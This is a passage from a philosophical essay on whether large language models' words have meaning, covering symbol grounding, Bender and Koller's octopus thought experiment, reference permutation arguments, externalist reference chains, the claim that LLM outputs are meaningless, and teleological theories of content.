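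Searle's examples don't help to identify the powers either. The account of thirst explains what causes a feeling, but not how anything in the brain comes to be about water. He compared meaning to milk and to the sugar that plants make, which no simulation can produce, but we have no test for meaning like the ones we have for milk. He later tied meaning to states that are at least potentially conscious, so the missing explanation depends on an explanation of consciousness.

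Engineers have copied some of the nervous system's powers without copying its chemistry. In the 1980s Carver Mead's group at the California Institute of Technology built a chip based on a cat's retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye. The chip responds to real light, and its output closely resembles a real retina's. The group could tell it worked because biologists already knew what signals a retina sends. To check an artificial brain for meaning in the same way, we would first have to know what real brains do that gives their states meaning.

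## Can relations among words fix what the words are about?

Mead's artificial retina responds to light, but an LLM trained on text alone receives only words. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Harnad (1990) asked how symbols could get their meaning from nothing but other symbols. In his example, someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. They look up one meaningless string of symbols, find more meaningless symbols, and never reach anything they understand.

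Harnad distinguished two versions of this task. Someone who already speaks English might manage it, as people who decipher ancient scripts do, because they can guess what the writers were likely to be talking about. A learner with no first language has no such starting point. Harnad thought the task was impossible for this learner, even with the whole of Chinese literature added to the dictionary.

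The symbol grounding problem is to explain how a system's symbols can have meaning for the system, not just for the people who read them. Harnad proposed connecting some words to sensory experience. A system would learn to recognise and name horses and stripes from that experience. It could then learn "zebra" from the description "horse with stripes" and recognise the first zebra it saw. Harnad suggested that neural networks could do the recognising. LLMs are also neural networks, but one trained only on text receives the word "horse" without any sensory input from horses.

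### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the problem to language models with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable between them. It knows no English and can't visit the islands, but it is very good at statistics, and over time it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

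The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it repeats something B often said, "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept this, but only because she reads a meaning into it. Then a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would fail here because a useful answer requires matching words to real things.

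They defined meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), in which e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use it to communicate. To understand e is to work out i. Text contains only the expressions, so they concluded that no amount of it could teach a system how the two are related. Their argument would be stronger if expressions revealed as little about i as people's names reveal about their phone numbers. But people choose their words because of what they want to talk about, so text carries some information about i.

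Bender and Koller also tried GPT-2. One reply about the bear recommended punching it with a stick and running to the store, and another recommended placing the sticks over your head. When they asked GPT-2 to continue "Three plus five equals", it gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They wrote that this problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM", meaning any system that learns only by predicting text.

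The prediction about arithmetic failed the same year, when OpenAI reported that GPT-3, which had learned only by predicting text, could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly after a few examples in its prompt. Today's chatbots also give usable advice about catapults and bears. They learned from much more informative text than the octopus did, since survival guides discuss bears at length and the two islanders' everyday conversations probably don't.

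The essay *To Dissect an Octopus* defends Bender and Koller by pointing out that the catapult and the bear were illustrations, not tests, so a system that handles them well needn't refute the argument. This is half right, because Bender and Koller made two claims. The first is that a system with access only to form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, which the progress of LLMs has made much harder to believe. The second is that such a system doesn't learn meaning, which could be true even if the octopus answered every message perfectly. But then Bender and Koller can't use the octopus's mistakes as evidence for the second claim, and would need an argument more like Searle's.

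Text also contains some of the things that words refer to. If the islanders use commas, the octopus encounters them often, so "comma" is much easier for it to learn than "coconut". Bender and Koller accept something similar about computer code. Programs posted online often include tests that pair an input with the correct output, and a system that its developers had equipped to interpret these tests could conceivably learn what the code means. Their argument also doesn't apply to the many current models that learn from pictures with captions, because they allow that a system could learn meaning from text combined with something else.

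They also appeal to how children learn. Dutch children who choose to watch German television don't pick up German from it, and toddlers learn an object's name when an adult is attending to it with them, but not when the speaker is behind a screen. This is good evidence about children, but it doesn't show that a very different learner, with vastly more text, needs the same help. In 2022, language-processing researchers were about evenly split on whether a text-only model could understand language, according to a survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*.

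### Meaning as a place in a web

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, replied that Bender and Koller had simply assumed that meaning depends on reference, the relation between a word and what it stands for. "Justice" means something to us, although we can't point to an object it stands for. So does "perpetual motion machine", although no such machine could exist.

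Even a word for an ordinary object may depend less on reference than it seems. We can imagine postage stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house, and stamps that intelligent ants make out of scent. We would recognise them all as stamps because we know that a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. On this view, "stamp" gets its meaning from its connections with "pay", "letter" and "deliver".

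Philosophers call this theory conceptual role semantics. Ned Block, who invented the lookup machine, set out a version of it in 1986. For example, the equation f = ma relates force, mass and acceleration without quite defining any of them. Most people can say little about what forces and masses ultimately are, but they can still think about the equation and use it.

Piantadosi and Hill argue that a system can learn these connections from text, because human concepts shaped the text. In the same way, physicists could work out a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements, because gravity produced them. Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that LLMs have everything people have. They treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, and compare the octopus to people who don't know that water is H₂O. Such people couldn't pick out water by its chemical composition, but they still mean something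 by "water".

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people who know no chemistry can recognise water by drinking it, whereas the octopus has no way to recognise a coconut. The example of "justice" is limited in a similar way, since we connect justice with theft, prisons and shared cakes, which we do encounter. One word can have meaning without a referent, but that doesn't show that every word in a language could. Similarly, Harnad's "zebra" can get its meaning from "horse" only if "horse" already has one. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) makes this point about theories that explain meaning by inference, which also need some contact with the world, such as someone pointing and saying "this is a cat". Millière and Buckner note that Block's own version included links to sensory input and behaviour, which LLMs don't have in any straightforward way.

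Another difficulty is holism. If a word's meaning is its place in the whole web, then any change to the web could change every meaning in it. Piantadosi and Hill accept a mild form of this. They say the invention of credit cards slightly shifted the meaning of "postage stamp" by changing what counts as payment. But then someone who has never heard of credit cards means something different by "stamp" than everyone else does, and two LLMs that learned from different text might have no meanings in common. A defender can reply that a word's role only needs to be similar from one person to another. That seems sensible, but it requires a measure of similarity that counts only the links that matter for meaning.

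LLMs also may not learn the right sort of link between words. "Hot" and "cold" appear in very similar sentences, yet if the soup is hot, it follows that it isn't cold. An inference, unlike a correlation, can be correct or mistaken as well as strong or weak. Millière and Buckner consider it unclear whether the correlations a model learns are inferential roles or only simulate them.

Piantadosi and Hill would answer that the training data can't tell us which links a model has learned, so we have to examine how its internal states affect each other. Some findings from inside networks support them. When Claude answered the question about the pregnant patient, for example, it reached its answer through an intermediate step, preeclampsia. This process is organised much more like an inference than like a habit of putting certain words together. It is harder to explain what would make such a step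 *correct* for the model, though some philosophers think that functions acquired in training could supply the standard.

### Swapping the Sun, the Earth and the Moon

In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman made an argument that Hilary Putnam later applied to reference. It implies that even if an LLM learned every inferential link perfectly, those links wouldn't determine what any of its words are about.

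A tiny language could have three names, "Sun", "Earth" and "Moon", and two predicates, "is a star" and "orbits", where a body orbits only the thing it goes round most directly. We can reinterpret every word in this language by replacing the Sun with the Earth, the Earth with the Moon, and the Moon with the Sun in whatever the word names or applies to.

| Word | Usual reading | Swapped reading |
|---|---|---|
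| "Sun" | The Sun | The Earth |
| "Earth" | The Earth | The Moon |
| "Moon" | The Moon | The Sun |
| "is a star" | True of the Sun | True of the Earth |
| "orbits" | Earth and Sun; Moon and Earth | Moon and Earth; Sun and Moon |

Every word now refers to something different, but every sentence keeps its truth value. "The Earth orbits the Sun", which was true, is now about the Moon and the Earth. It is still true because that pair is on the new list for "orbits". "The Moon is a star", which was false, is now about the Sun. It is still false because "is a star" now applies only to the Earth. The language has twelve simple sentences like these, including odd ones such as "The Sun orbits the Sun". The same three are true in both readings, and the other nine are false.

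This works for any number of objects. Let I(n) be the object that a name n refers to, let I(P) be the set of objects that a predicate P is true of, and let π be a rule that swaps the objects around. The new reading, I′, is

I′(n) = π(I(n))

I′(P) = {π(x) : x is in I(P)}

The object n now names is in P's new set exactly when the object it named before was in P's old set. Relations such as "orbits" work the same way, but with pairs of objects instead of single ones. Longer sentences also keep their truth values, because we build them from simple ones with words such as "not", "and" and "everything", and the swap doesn't change which objects there are. So every valid inference stays valid, and each word keeps its place in the web but is now about something else.

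Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that any collection with enough objects can be given any structure, provided that we may choose which pairs count as related. So if we say only that the world has a certain structure, we say little more than how many things there are. In 1981, Putnam showed how to swap what words refer to so that sentences keep their truth values in every possible situation, not only in the actual one. Adding more sentences, such as "'Earth' refers to the Earth", doesn't fix what words refer to either, because we can reinterpret "refers" too.

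*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) applies a similar thought to LLMs by imagining a community that speaks English\*, which has the same syntax as English but wildly different meanings. If the community's texts had the same statistical properties as ours, an LLM would plausibly learn the same weights from them. This could happen with the swapped language, because its speakers could truthfully write every sentence about the Sun, the Earth and the Moon that we can. They would differ from us only outside the text, for example by looking at the ground when they said "Sun".

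Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue against the view that logical words, at least, get their meaning from inference alone. On that view, to understand "and" is just to know that we may infer A from "A and B", and "A and B" from A together with B. They object that an electronic component called an AND gate follows the same pattern, whether its two states represent true and false, bright and dim, or nothing at all. Its output voltage is high only if both inputs are high. If high stands for "true", the gate computes "and", but if high stands for "false", the same gate computes "or". The rules therefore give "and" its meaning only if the sentences it joins can already be true or false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that an LLM's sentences can be true or false, but on other grounds, so the gate alone doesn't show that an LLM's "and" is meaningless.

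### How many things fit the web?

The swapped reading of "orbits" is bizarre because it relates the Moon to the Earth and the Sun to the Moon, pairs that have nothing in common except that we put them on a list. The philosopher David Lewis replied to Putnam that some properties and relations are more natural than others because they mark real similarities between things. He argued that words refer to the natural ones if their use allows it. Orbiting is a natural relation, so "orbits" refers to orbiting.

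If Lewis is right, the web of words and the nature of the world together fix reference, without an interpreter. The system's words would then have a meaning that nobody else gave them, but that meaning would depend partly on the world outside the system, because which relations are natural is a fact about the world. The reply also assumes that only one natural reading fits the web, which is more plausible for a rich web than for a small one.

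Geometry shows why a rich set of relations helps fix what words are about. You can place a square on itself in eight ways, by turning it or flipping it over, so you can't tell which corner is which from the distances between them. An irregular four-sided shape usually fits on itself in only one way. If the words of a language form a large, irregular pattern, and things in the world form the same pattern, there may be only one way to match the words to the things.

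*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou et al., 2021) tests this question with colour words. It compares language models' vectors for colour terms with a standard map of colours on which distance reflects how different two colours look to people. The models had learned only from text, but the two patterns matched to a significant degree, and better for warm colours than for cool ones. Abdou and colleagues consider a perfect match unlikely, because much besides perception affects how people use colour words. Piantadosi and Hill cite a further study in which LLMs could line up such a pattern with the real one after a few examples. Each of those examples serves to point at something, though, so the study shows that a little grounding helps a lot but doesn't show that a system can do without any.

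In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a translator from one text model's vector space to another's without giving it any matching pairs of vectors. Its translations came close to the vectors that the second model produced for the same texts. This shows that models trained on text learn similar patterns, but not that those patterns match the world.

In 2025, Dominik Schnaus and colleagues compared text models with image models. Using only the distances between items within each model, they could often match words to categories of pictures, at least for small sets of categories. Bender and Koller had used a similar set-up, text plus unconnected photographs, as an example in which a system obviously couldn't learn what words refer to. Their test required more, such as counting the jumping dogs in a picture, but the new result shows that the text and pictures contain some of the information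 they thought was missing. They had also conceded that learning to translate accurately between two languages from unpaired texts would seem to contradict their view, but argued that accurate translation may not require understanding.

These results are strong evidence that text contains information about what its words refer to. But discovering what words refer to is different from making them refer to it. When Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B in 1952, he used patterns in the script to help work out what Greek scribes had written about sheep and chariots more than three thousand years earlier. The tablets were about sheep before he deciphered them, because of how the scribes had used them. A match between a model's vectors and a set of photographs may likewise reveal what the writers of its training text were talking about, without making the model's own states about anything.

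If matching were all there is to reference for a model, its states would refer to everything they match equally well. Suppose there were a second pair of islands far away, with different people, different coconuts and, by coincidence, exactly the same messages. The octopus's web of words would fit both pairs of islands perfectly, and Lewis's appeal to natural properties couldn't separate them, because one coconut is as natural as another. If the octopus's word "coconut" is about any particular coconuts, it must be about the ones A and B were discussing, because its cable runs to their islands.

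## Can an AI's words get their meaning from ours?

The octopus's cable matters because it connects the octopus to people who already use "coconut" for coconuts. Many philosophers think our own words depend on similar connections. According to *externalism*, what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind, such as how the speaker learned the word. LLMs learned "coconut" from people who had seen and eaten coconuts, so if externalism is right, the word might refer to coconuts when LLMs use it too.

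### How people pass names on

In lectures he gave in 1970, Saul Kripke argued against an older theory that a name refers to whoever best fits the description the speaker associates with it. Suppose a pupil's only belief about Aristotle is that he wrote the *Iliad*. The theory implies that the pupil's word "Aristotle" refers to Homer, so the belief is true. But the pupil's belief is plainly about Aristotle, and it is false.

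Kripke proposed instead that a name spreads along a chain. Aristotle's parents named him, other people picked the name up from them, and speakers passed it on until it reached the pupil. The pupil refers to the man at the start of the chain, even without remembering where the name came from. A defender of descriptions could reply that the pupil does have a suitable description, "the person other people call Aristotle", but it picks out the right man only because other people already use the name to refer to him.

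Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about general words. Most people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if they point at an elm and say "This is a beech", they have said something false. Their word refers to beeches because they defer to people who can tell the trees apart. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. He also imagined a planet, Twin Earth, whose lakes hold a liquid that seems exactly like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water" but been talking about different liquids.

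In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam described an ant that, while crawling across sand, happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill or a picture of him, so it hasn't drawn him. Resemblance is therefore not enough for reference, and it isn't necessary either, since the letters in "Winston Churchill" look nothing like the man.

### Is a language model like the ant?

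Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) adapt Putnam's example in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* Some ants leave a trail that happens to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a logic student, sends the same sentence in a text message. All he knows of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano comes from a short article that wrongly credits Peano with Kurt Gödel's proof. Luke has said something false about Peano, but the ants haven't said anything. Suppose an LLM learns from the same article and produces the same sentence. The model has had no contact with Peano, but Luke hasn't either, and his message is still about Peano.

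This answers Bender and Koller's argument that a system can't get from form to meaning. The words in the training text have a history of use, so the text is more than form. That history can determine what a word refers to even if the speaker doesn't know the history. It also distinguishes our language from the swapped one. If a model had learned from the swapped language, its word "Earth" would refer to the Moon, even if its weights matched those of a model that learned from ours. Externalists accept the same result for people on Twin Earth.

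Mandelkern and Linzen think the important question is whether an LLM belongs to a community of speakers, and they leave it open. They imagine Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber, connected to the world only by a screen of text that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would agree that Izzy's words refer, so someone can refer to things despite being isolated from them. But Izzy has a human mind and presumably wants to get out, so his case doesn't show that an LLM also belongs to the community.

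### Does borrowing a name take an intention?

Kripke added a condition that seems to exclude LLMs. When you pick up a name, you must intend to use it for the same thing as the person you heard it from. If you hear "Napoleon" and decide to give the name to your pet aardvark, you haven't joined the chain that leads back to the emperor. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Putnam required a similar intention. Mandelkern and Linzen think the intention can be very slight, like that of a child who has never thought about reference, but they don't claim LLMs have it.

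Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that LLMs have no intentions and argues that their words refer anyway. Kripke's condition is meant to keep later uses of a name in line with earlier ones. People do this by forming an intention when they learn the name. They then use it automatically, and it keeps its reference unless they decide to use it differently. In an LLM, Koch argues, design replaces the original intention, because developers build the model to use words as they are used in the training text.

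In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green objects that LLMs don't use words as we do. They work with vectors, and they can't see the red beach ball that a sentence describes. Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that his own claim is about what developers build a model to do, not how the model does it. He adds that a person who couldn't apologise or give warnings could still refer to people by name.

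*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* makes a more serious objection. Training uses people's posts only as data about word sequences, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the books say. On this view, the chain breaks during training. The outputs can still be true or false, but only because the designers intended the system to give true answers. A thermostat's display can truly report the temperature for the same reason.

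The comparison with counting underestimates how much survives training. We can learn almost nothing about what the philosophers were discussing by counting how often "and" occurs, but an LLM connects "Peano" with arithmetic because people writing about Peano did. The paper is right that nothing in training resembles a listener deciding to adopt a name, so the disagreement is about how much a chain requires.

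Jessica Pepp thinks an AI's words need very little to get their meaning from ours. As Millière and Buckner explain, she argues that mechanical repetition can pass on reference, citing cases of involuntary reference and children's speech. If someone mutters "Aristotle" in their sleep, for instance, the word still seems to be Aristotle's name. In *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp distinguishes the meaning speakers give their words through their beliefs and intentions from the meaning words have in the language. Human speech has both, but LLM output has only the second. Emma Borg also thinks LLM outputs inherit their meaning, and attributes this to deference to the linguistic community. On these views the words refer, but the model itself may not refer to anything.

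### New sentences from old words

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared LLMs to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written, including true sentences, without understanding it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) call this idea "bibliotechnism" and develop it in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word has basic reference, which only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce. The same word on a photocopy of the page has derivative reference, and would have it even if the page had blown into a broken photocopier.

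But LLMs write sentences that don't appear in their training text. Lederman and Mahowald compare several simpler devices to show how a new sentence could inherit meaning.

| Device | Do the words refer? | Does the whole sentence have a meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| A photocopier | Yes | Yes |
| A program that copies single words at random | Yes | No, even if they happen to form a sentence |
| A program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names | Yes | Yes |

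The last program might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The result is false, but it has a meaning because the program reliably preserves the original's structure. Preserving grammar isn't enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald therefore require a model to be sensitive to whether its training text is intelligible. They think LLMs pass this test, because LLMs write sensible text after learning from sensible text and would presumably write gibberish if they had learned from gibberish.

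Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that LLMs respond only to statistical patterns that accompany intelligibility, so training on English\*, their imagined language with different meanings, would make no difference to the outputs. But a photocopier responds only to ink, and it would print the same marks whether the page was in English or English\*. The copy of an English\* page would still mean what the page meant in English\*. So a device can transmit meaning even if it responds only to marks.

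### Names that a model makes up

Bibliotechnism has more trouble with new names. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for them and state true facts under that name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who sat on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution, grew increasingly paranoid and was executed. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had used it for him in the training text. A model can also draw a picture with keyboard characters and name the parts of the picture, which didn't exist until the model drew them.

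Human intentions might provide the missing link at four points, but Lederman and Mahowald see a problem with each:

- *Human feedback in post-training.* Base models, which have had none, would probably do the task well enough too.
- *The developers' intentions.* Two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the chatbot's words had a meaning.
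- *The user's intentions.* A random process could produce the same prompt by chance, and "Marion Starlight" would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- *The reader's intentions.* Words that the wind has blown into the sand are just as readable, but they have no meaning.

This may be less of a problem than it seems. Kripke allowed that someone can introduce a name by description, and Koch thinks that an LLM could in principle do this. The description of Marion Starlight uses ordinary words, which could get their meaning from the training text, so the new name could get its reference from the description. But the description also largely fits Robespierre's ally Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and went to the guillotine on the same day. If the name definitely refers to Robespierre, something other than the description must have settled that, most likely the model's earlier choice.

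Lederman and Mahowald suggest the simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to Robespierre, though this is evidence of real intentions only on some theories of intention. Pepp suggests the model may need only a more basic ability to have a particular thing in mind. Either way, something in the model helps determine what the name refers to, so the model is no longer just passing on what people wrote.

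### The argument that LLM outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject all these attempts to find meaning in what LLMs write. Their argument is short:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions.
2. LLMs don't have those intentions.
3. Therefore, LLM outputs have no meaning.

One argument for the premise about intentions uses ambiguous sentences. Sita sees a cricket bat in the window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they assume she means that. Most people would still judge that Sita said something false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant.

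Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses and either could own them, which gives four readings. If Sita needs her glasses to see that far, we would naturally assume she is wearing them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think only the speaker's intention can determine which reading is right, so nothing would determine it if an LLM produced these sentences.

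They then extend the argument to every word. Sounds and marks mean nothing in themselves, and the same marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages. Conventions give them a meaning, but something has to determine which conventions apply. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English, so the speaker's intention must determine which variety they are speaking. By the same reasoning, speaking English rather than some other possible language with the same words requires an intention. The intention can be implicit. It is enough that Sita's thought about the flying animal leads her to say "bat".

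### Do words need an intention behind them?

Externalists can reply that a word can refer to something without anyone having a particular intention to refer to it. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* describes a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email address. Their bank's computer sends an offer addressed to "Samuel". Nobody at the bank has either man in mind, but the name still refers to one of them, because it came from his account. Hattiangadi and Schoubye might answer that the bank's staff and programmers had general intentions about such messages, but LLM developers have general intentions of this kind too.

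Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* gives the example of a judge who says "I hereby sentence you". The words mean what they do partly because of the judge's office and the rules of the court, not the judge's private intentions.

The bat example also proves less than Hattiangadi and Schoubye need. If nothing determines which kind of bat an LLM's sentence is about, the sentence is ambiguous, but it still can't mean that a piano is stuck in the window. To show that it has no meaning at all, they need the further claim that only an intention can select English from all the possible languages. Externalists answer instead that the model's words are English because they come from people who were writing English.

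Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that history helps to determine what names refer to, but they hold, like Kripke, that a speaker must intend to defer to earlier users. They argue that picking up a word from a community isn't enough, since someone can pick up the name "Napoleon" and give it to an aardvark. Koch replies that the aardvark's owner breaks the chain linking the name to its earlier use by deciding to use it differently. The example shows that a contrary intention can break a chain, but it doesn't show that every link needs an intention of its own.

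Their objection to another externalist theory is stronger. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who defend externalism about AI in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), propose that a name in an AI system refers to the main source of the information the system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that millions of people are called Muhammad. If the main source of a model's information about the name is a famous boxer, the model would be referring to the boxer even when it tells another Muhammad his credit score. This is a good reason to reject the idea that a name has the same source every time it is used. But the name in the credit report, like the one in the email to Samuel, comes from the customer's record, so externalists can trace it to him through that record.

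The first premise therefore seems too strong as a claim about what words mean, but it is more plausible as a claim about what a speaker means by them. Grindrod (2024) draws a similar distinction in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*. A model may lack intentional mental states, but its outputs can still have meaning, because what words mean also depends on a language that already exists.

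### Do LLMs lack the intentions?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that LLMs don't have even implicit intentions. A tokenizer divides text without regard to meaning, and "bat" gets the same vector whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. The same kind of network can also learn from brain scans or protein structures, so they doubt that a language model can register that its data is language at all. A person giving directions from Jackson Heights to New York University would remember facts about the subway, but an LLM would only calculate which tokens are likely to come next.

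The claim about "bat" is true of the vector that enters the network, but not of the later vectors, which the layers have adjusted to the context. The intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers about Dallas and the pregnant patient also show that models don't rely only on which tokens tend to occur together.

These findings matter because Hattiangadi and Schoubye define an implicit intention as a connection from an inner representation to what the speaker says. A model comes close to meeting that definition if it has separate inner states for the two kinds of bat and one of those states leads it to write "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the states track two patterns in the word's use rather than animals and sports equipment. Borrowed reference can't settle what the states are about, because it explains only what the model's words are about, so the second premise remains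 open.

### Learning truths from meaningless sentences

People learn a lot from LLM outputs, which is surprising if those outputs mean nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this with "ersatz meaning", which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text. If you ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it answers that a bat can, you take "bat" to mean the animal because that reading answers your question and is more likely to teach you something. A reader could give ersatz meaning to a trail left by ants in the same way.

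But a reader who pretended that ant trails were English would rarely learn anything true. Pretending works with LLMs because the people who wrote the training text were mostly telling each other about real bats, in English. So the pretense view relies on the same history that externalists appeal to. This doesn't refute the view, since we can also learn a tree's age from its rings, even though the rings aren't words. Still, externalists have a simpler explanation of why reading the output as English works, which is that the output is English.

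This also makes better sense of mistakes. If an LLM writes that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, we want to say the sentence is false. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, it is false only on an interpretation we pretend is correct.

### True sentences that may mean nothing to the model

If the externalists are right, "Austin is the capital of Texas" is a true sentence about a city even when an LLM writes it. People can check it, quote it or contradict it, as they can with a sentence in a book. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) points out that an LLM, unlike a book, produces new responses to suit the context, but holds that any reference in those responses still comes from human language.

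An AI's words can get their meaning from ours without meaning anything to the AI, just as the true sentences in a photocopied biography mean nothing to the photocopier. Borrowing a word doesn't rule out meaning of one's own, because Luke borrowed the name "Peano" and still has a belief about Peano. But the chain that connects his text message to Peano would also connect a photocopy of it to Peano, so the chain can't explain why Luke has a belief and the photocopier doesn't. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* suggests that inherited links may not be enough for intrinsic meaning unless learning or selection has also given a system's states functions that involve the world.

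## Can training give a system meaning of its own?

A state can represent the world only if it could be wrong about it. Smoke carries information about fire because fires cause it. But when a smoke machine goes off at a concert, a person who smells the smoke and thinks there is a fire is mistaken, while the smoke itself is not. A theory of content must therefore explain what makes a state mistaken. If the meaning is to be original, the explanation can't rely on anyone's interpretation.

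### The frog and the pellet

When a fly passes a frog, certain cells in the frog's visual system fire and the frog snaps. It also snaps at bees, and at pellets that an experimenter flicks past it. On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. As Millière and Buckner explain, the firing would then mean "fly or bee" rather than "fly", and if pellets cause it too, it would mean "fly, bee or pellet". On this theory the frog can never be wrong, because anything that triggers the firing becomes part of what the firing means.

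The most common cause of a response doesn't determine what the response is about. A frog in a laboratory may see nothing but pellets. A rabbit may run from a hundred rustles when only three come from foxes, and its alarm is still about predators, because running unnecessarily harms it far less than failing to run from a fox.

Many philosophers appeal instead to function. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump, because pumping kept the ancestors of today's animals alive. A heart that stops pumping fails at its function, even if no one observes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, teleological theories apply this idea to the mind by holding that what a state represents depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it.

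Fred Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. The frog's cells fire for flies and pellets alike, but frogs have these cells because the cells indicated flies, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented it. Ruth Millikan looked instead at the parts of the animal that use the state. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when there was something to eat, so on her account the firing means that food is there, which is false when the object is a pellet.

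The theories still need an account of exactly what the firing represents. The cells respond to any small, dark, moving thing, and this helped frogs survive because many such things were nutritious. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* calls this the indeterminacy problem. If the firing means "small, dark, moving thing", the frog is not mistaken about the pellet. If it means "food", the frog is mistaken, but the firing represents a property that the frog's eye can't detect.

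Learning can select states too. A jay that gets sick after eating a monarch butterfly stops eating monarchs. An inner state that responds to orange and black wings now controls what the bird does, because such wings went with poison. If the jay then refuses a harmless butterfly with similar wings, it has made a mistake. Neither evolution nor this kind of learning requires anyone to interpret the state, so on these theories its meaning is original. A machine's states could have original intentionality in the same way if they carry information about something, the machine uses that information, and training kept the states because they carried it.

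### No meanings built in and none supplied

In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Taddeo and Floridi (2005) set a much stricter standard, the "zero semantical commitment condition". Designers may give a machine sensors, motors, memory and algorithms, but they may not build in any meanings, and nobody may supply meanings from outside. Taddeo and Floridi examined eight proposals for giving a machine's symbols meaning and concluded that all eight broke the condition.

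Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn categories from the senses. Taddeo and Floridi imagine a robot with a camera that learns the category "quadruped animal" this way. If people train the network with feedback, the category is theirs rather than the robot's. If the network finds patterns without feedback, its designers have still built in biases about what to look for, and someone has to check whether the patterns make sense.

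Another proposal used a robot that records its distance from an object at regular intervals, such as 2,000 mm and then 2,015 mm. The robot plots distance against time and groups similar graphs together, and the groups correspond to "chase", "escape" and "contact". Taddeo and Floridi object that the programmer supplied this graph format. In a third proposal, eight simulated agents learned words for coloured patches from a ninth agent, which had the whole vocabulary from the start.

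The last of the eight involves Kismet, a robot head built at MIT. Its trainer shows it a green object, says "green" and hides the object, then brings it back if Kismet makes a similar sound. Taddeo and Floridi think this differs little from uploading a lookup table. They add that Kismet uses "green" as a name for that one object, much as someone might call a black dog Blackie.

But children also learn "green" from people who already know what it means, and they are born with brains prepared for seeing and for language. Taddeo and Floridi accept this, but reply that we can take a child's inborn abilities and teachers for granted and not a machine's, because the problem is to explain how a machine could begin to have meanings at all.

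The condition is a fair demand on an explanation of where meaning first came from. Human history as a whole may meet it, since evolution produced our ancestors' first meaningful states without understanding anything. No individual child meets it, yet "green" means something to the child. So a machine that doesn't meet the condition could still have meaning of its own. The condition has proved hard to meet even for its inventors. They proposed a solution in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2007), but critics argued that it didn't meet the condition either.

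### The vector grounding problem

LLMs process vectors rather than symbols, but Harnad's dictionary problem still applies to them, because one list of numbers leads only to another. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, find that people discussing this problem use "grounding" to mean five different things.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects "dog" to |
|---|---|
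| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | The system's own stored sights, sounds and movements involving dogs |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | Another speaker's use of "dog", once both have checked that they mean the same |
| Epistemic | Facts about dogs in a database |

They argue that referential grounding is the one that matters, because the others connect one representation to another. A stored image of a dog can't explain how "dog" comes to be about dogs until we know what makes the image about dogs. (They allow a possible exception for logical words such as "and".)

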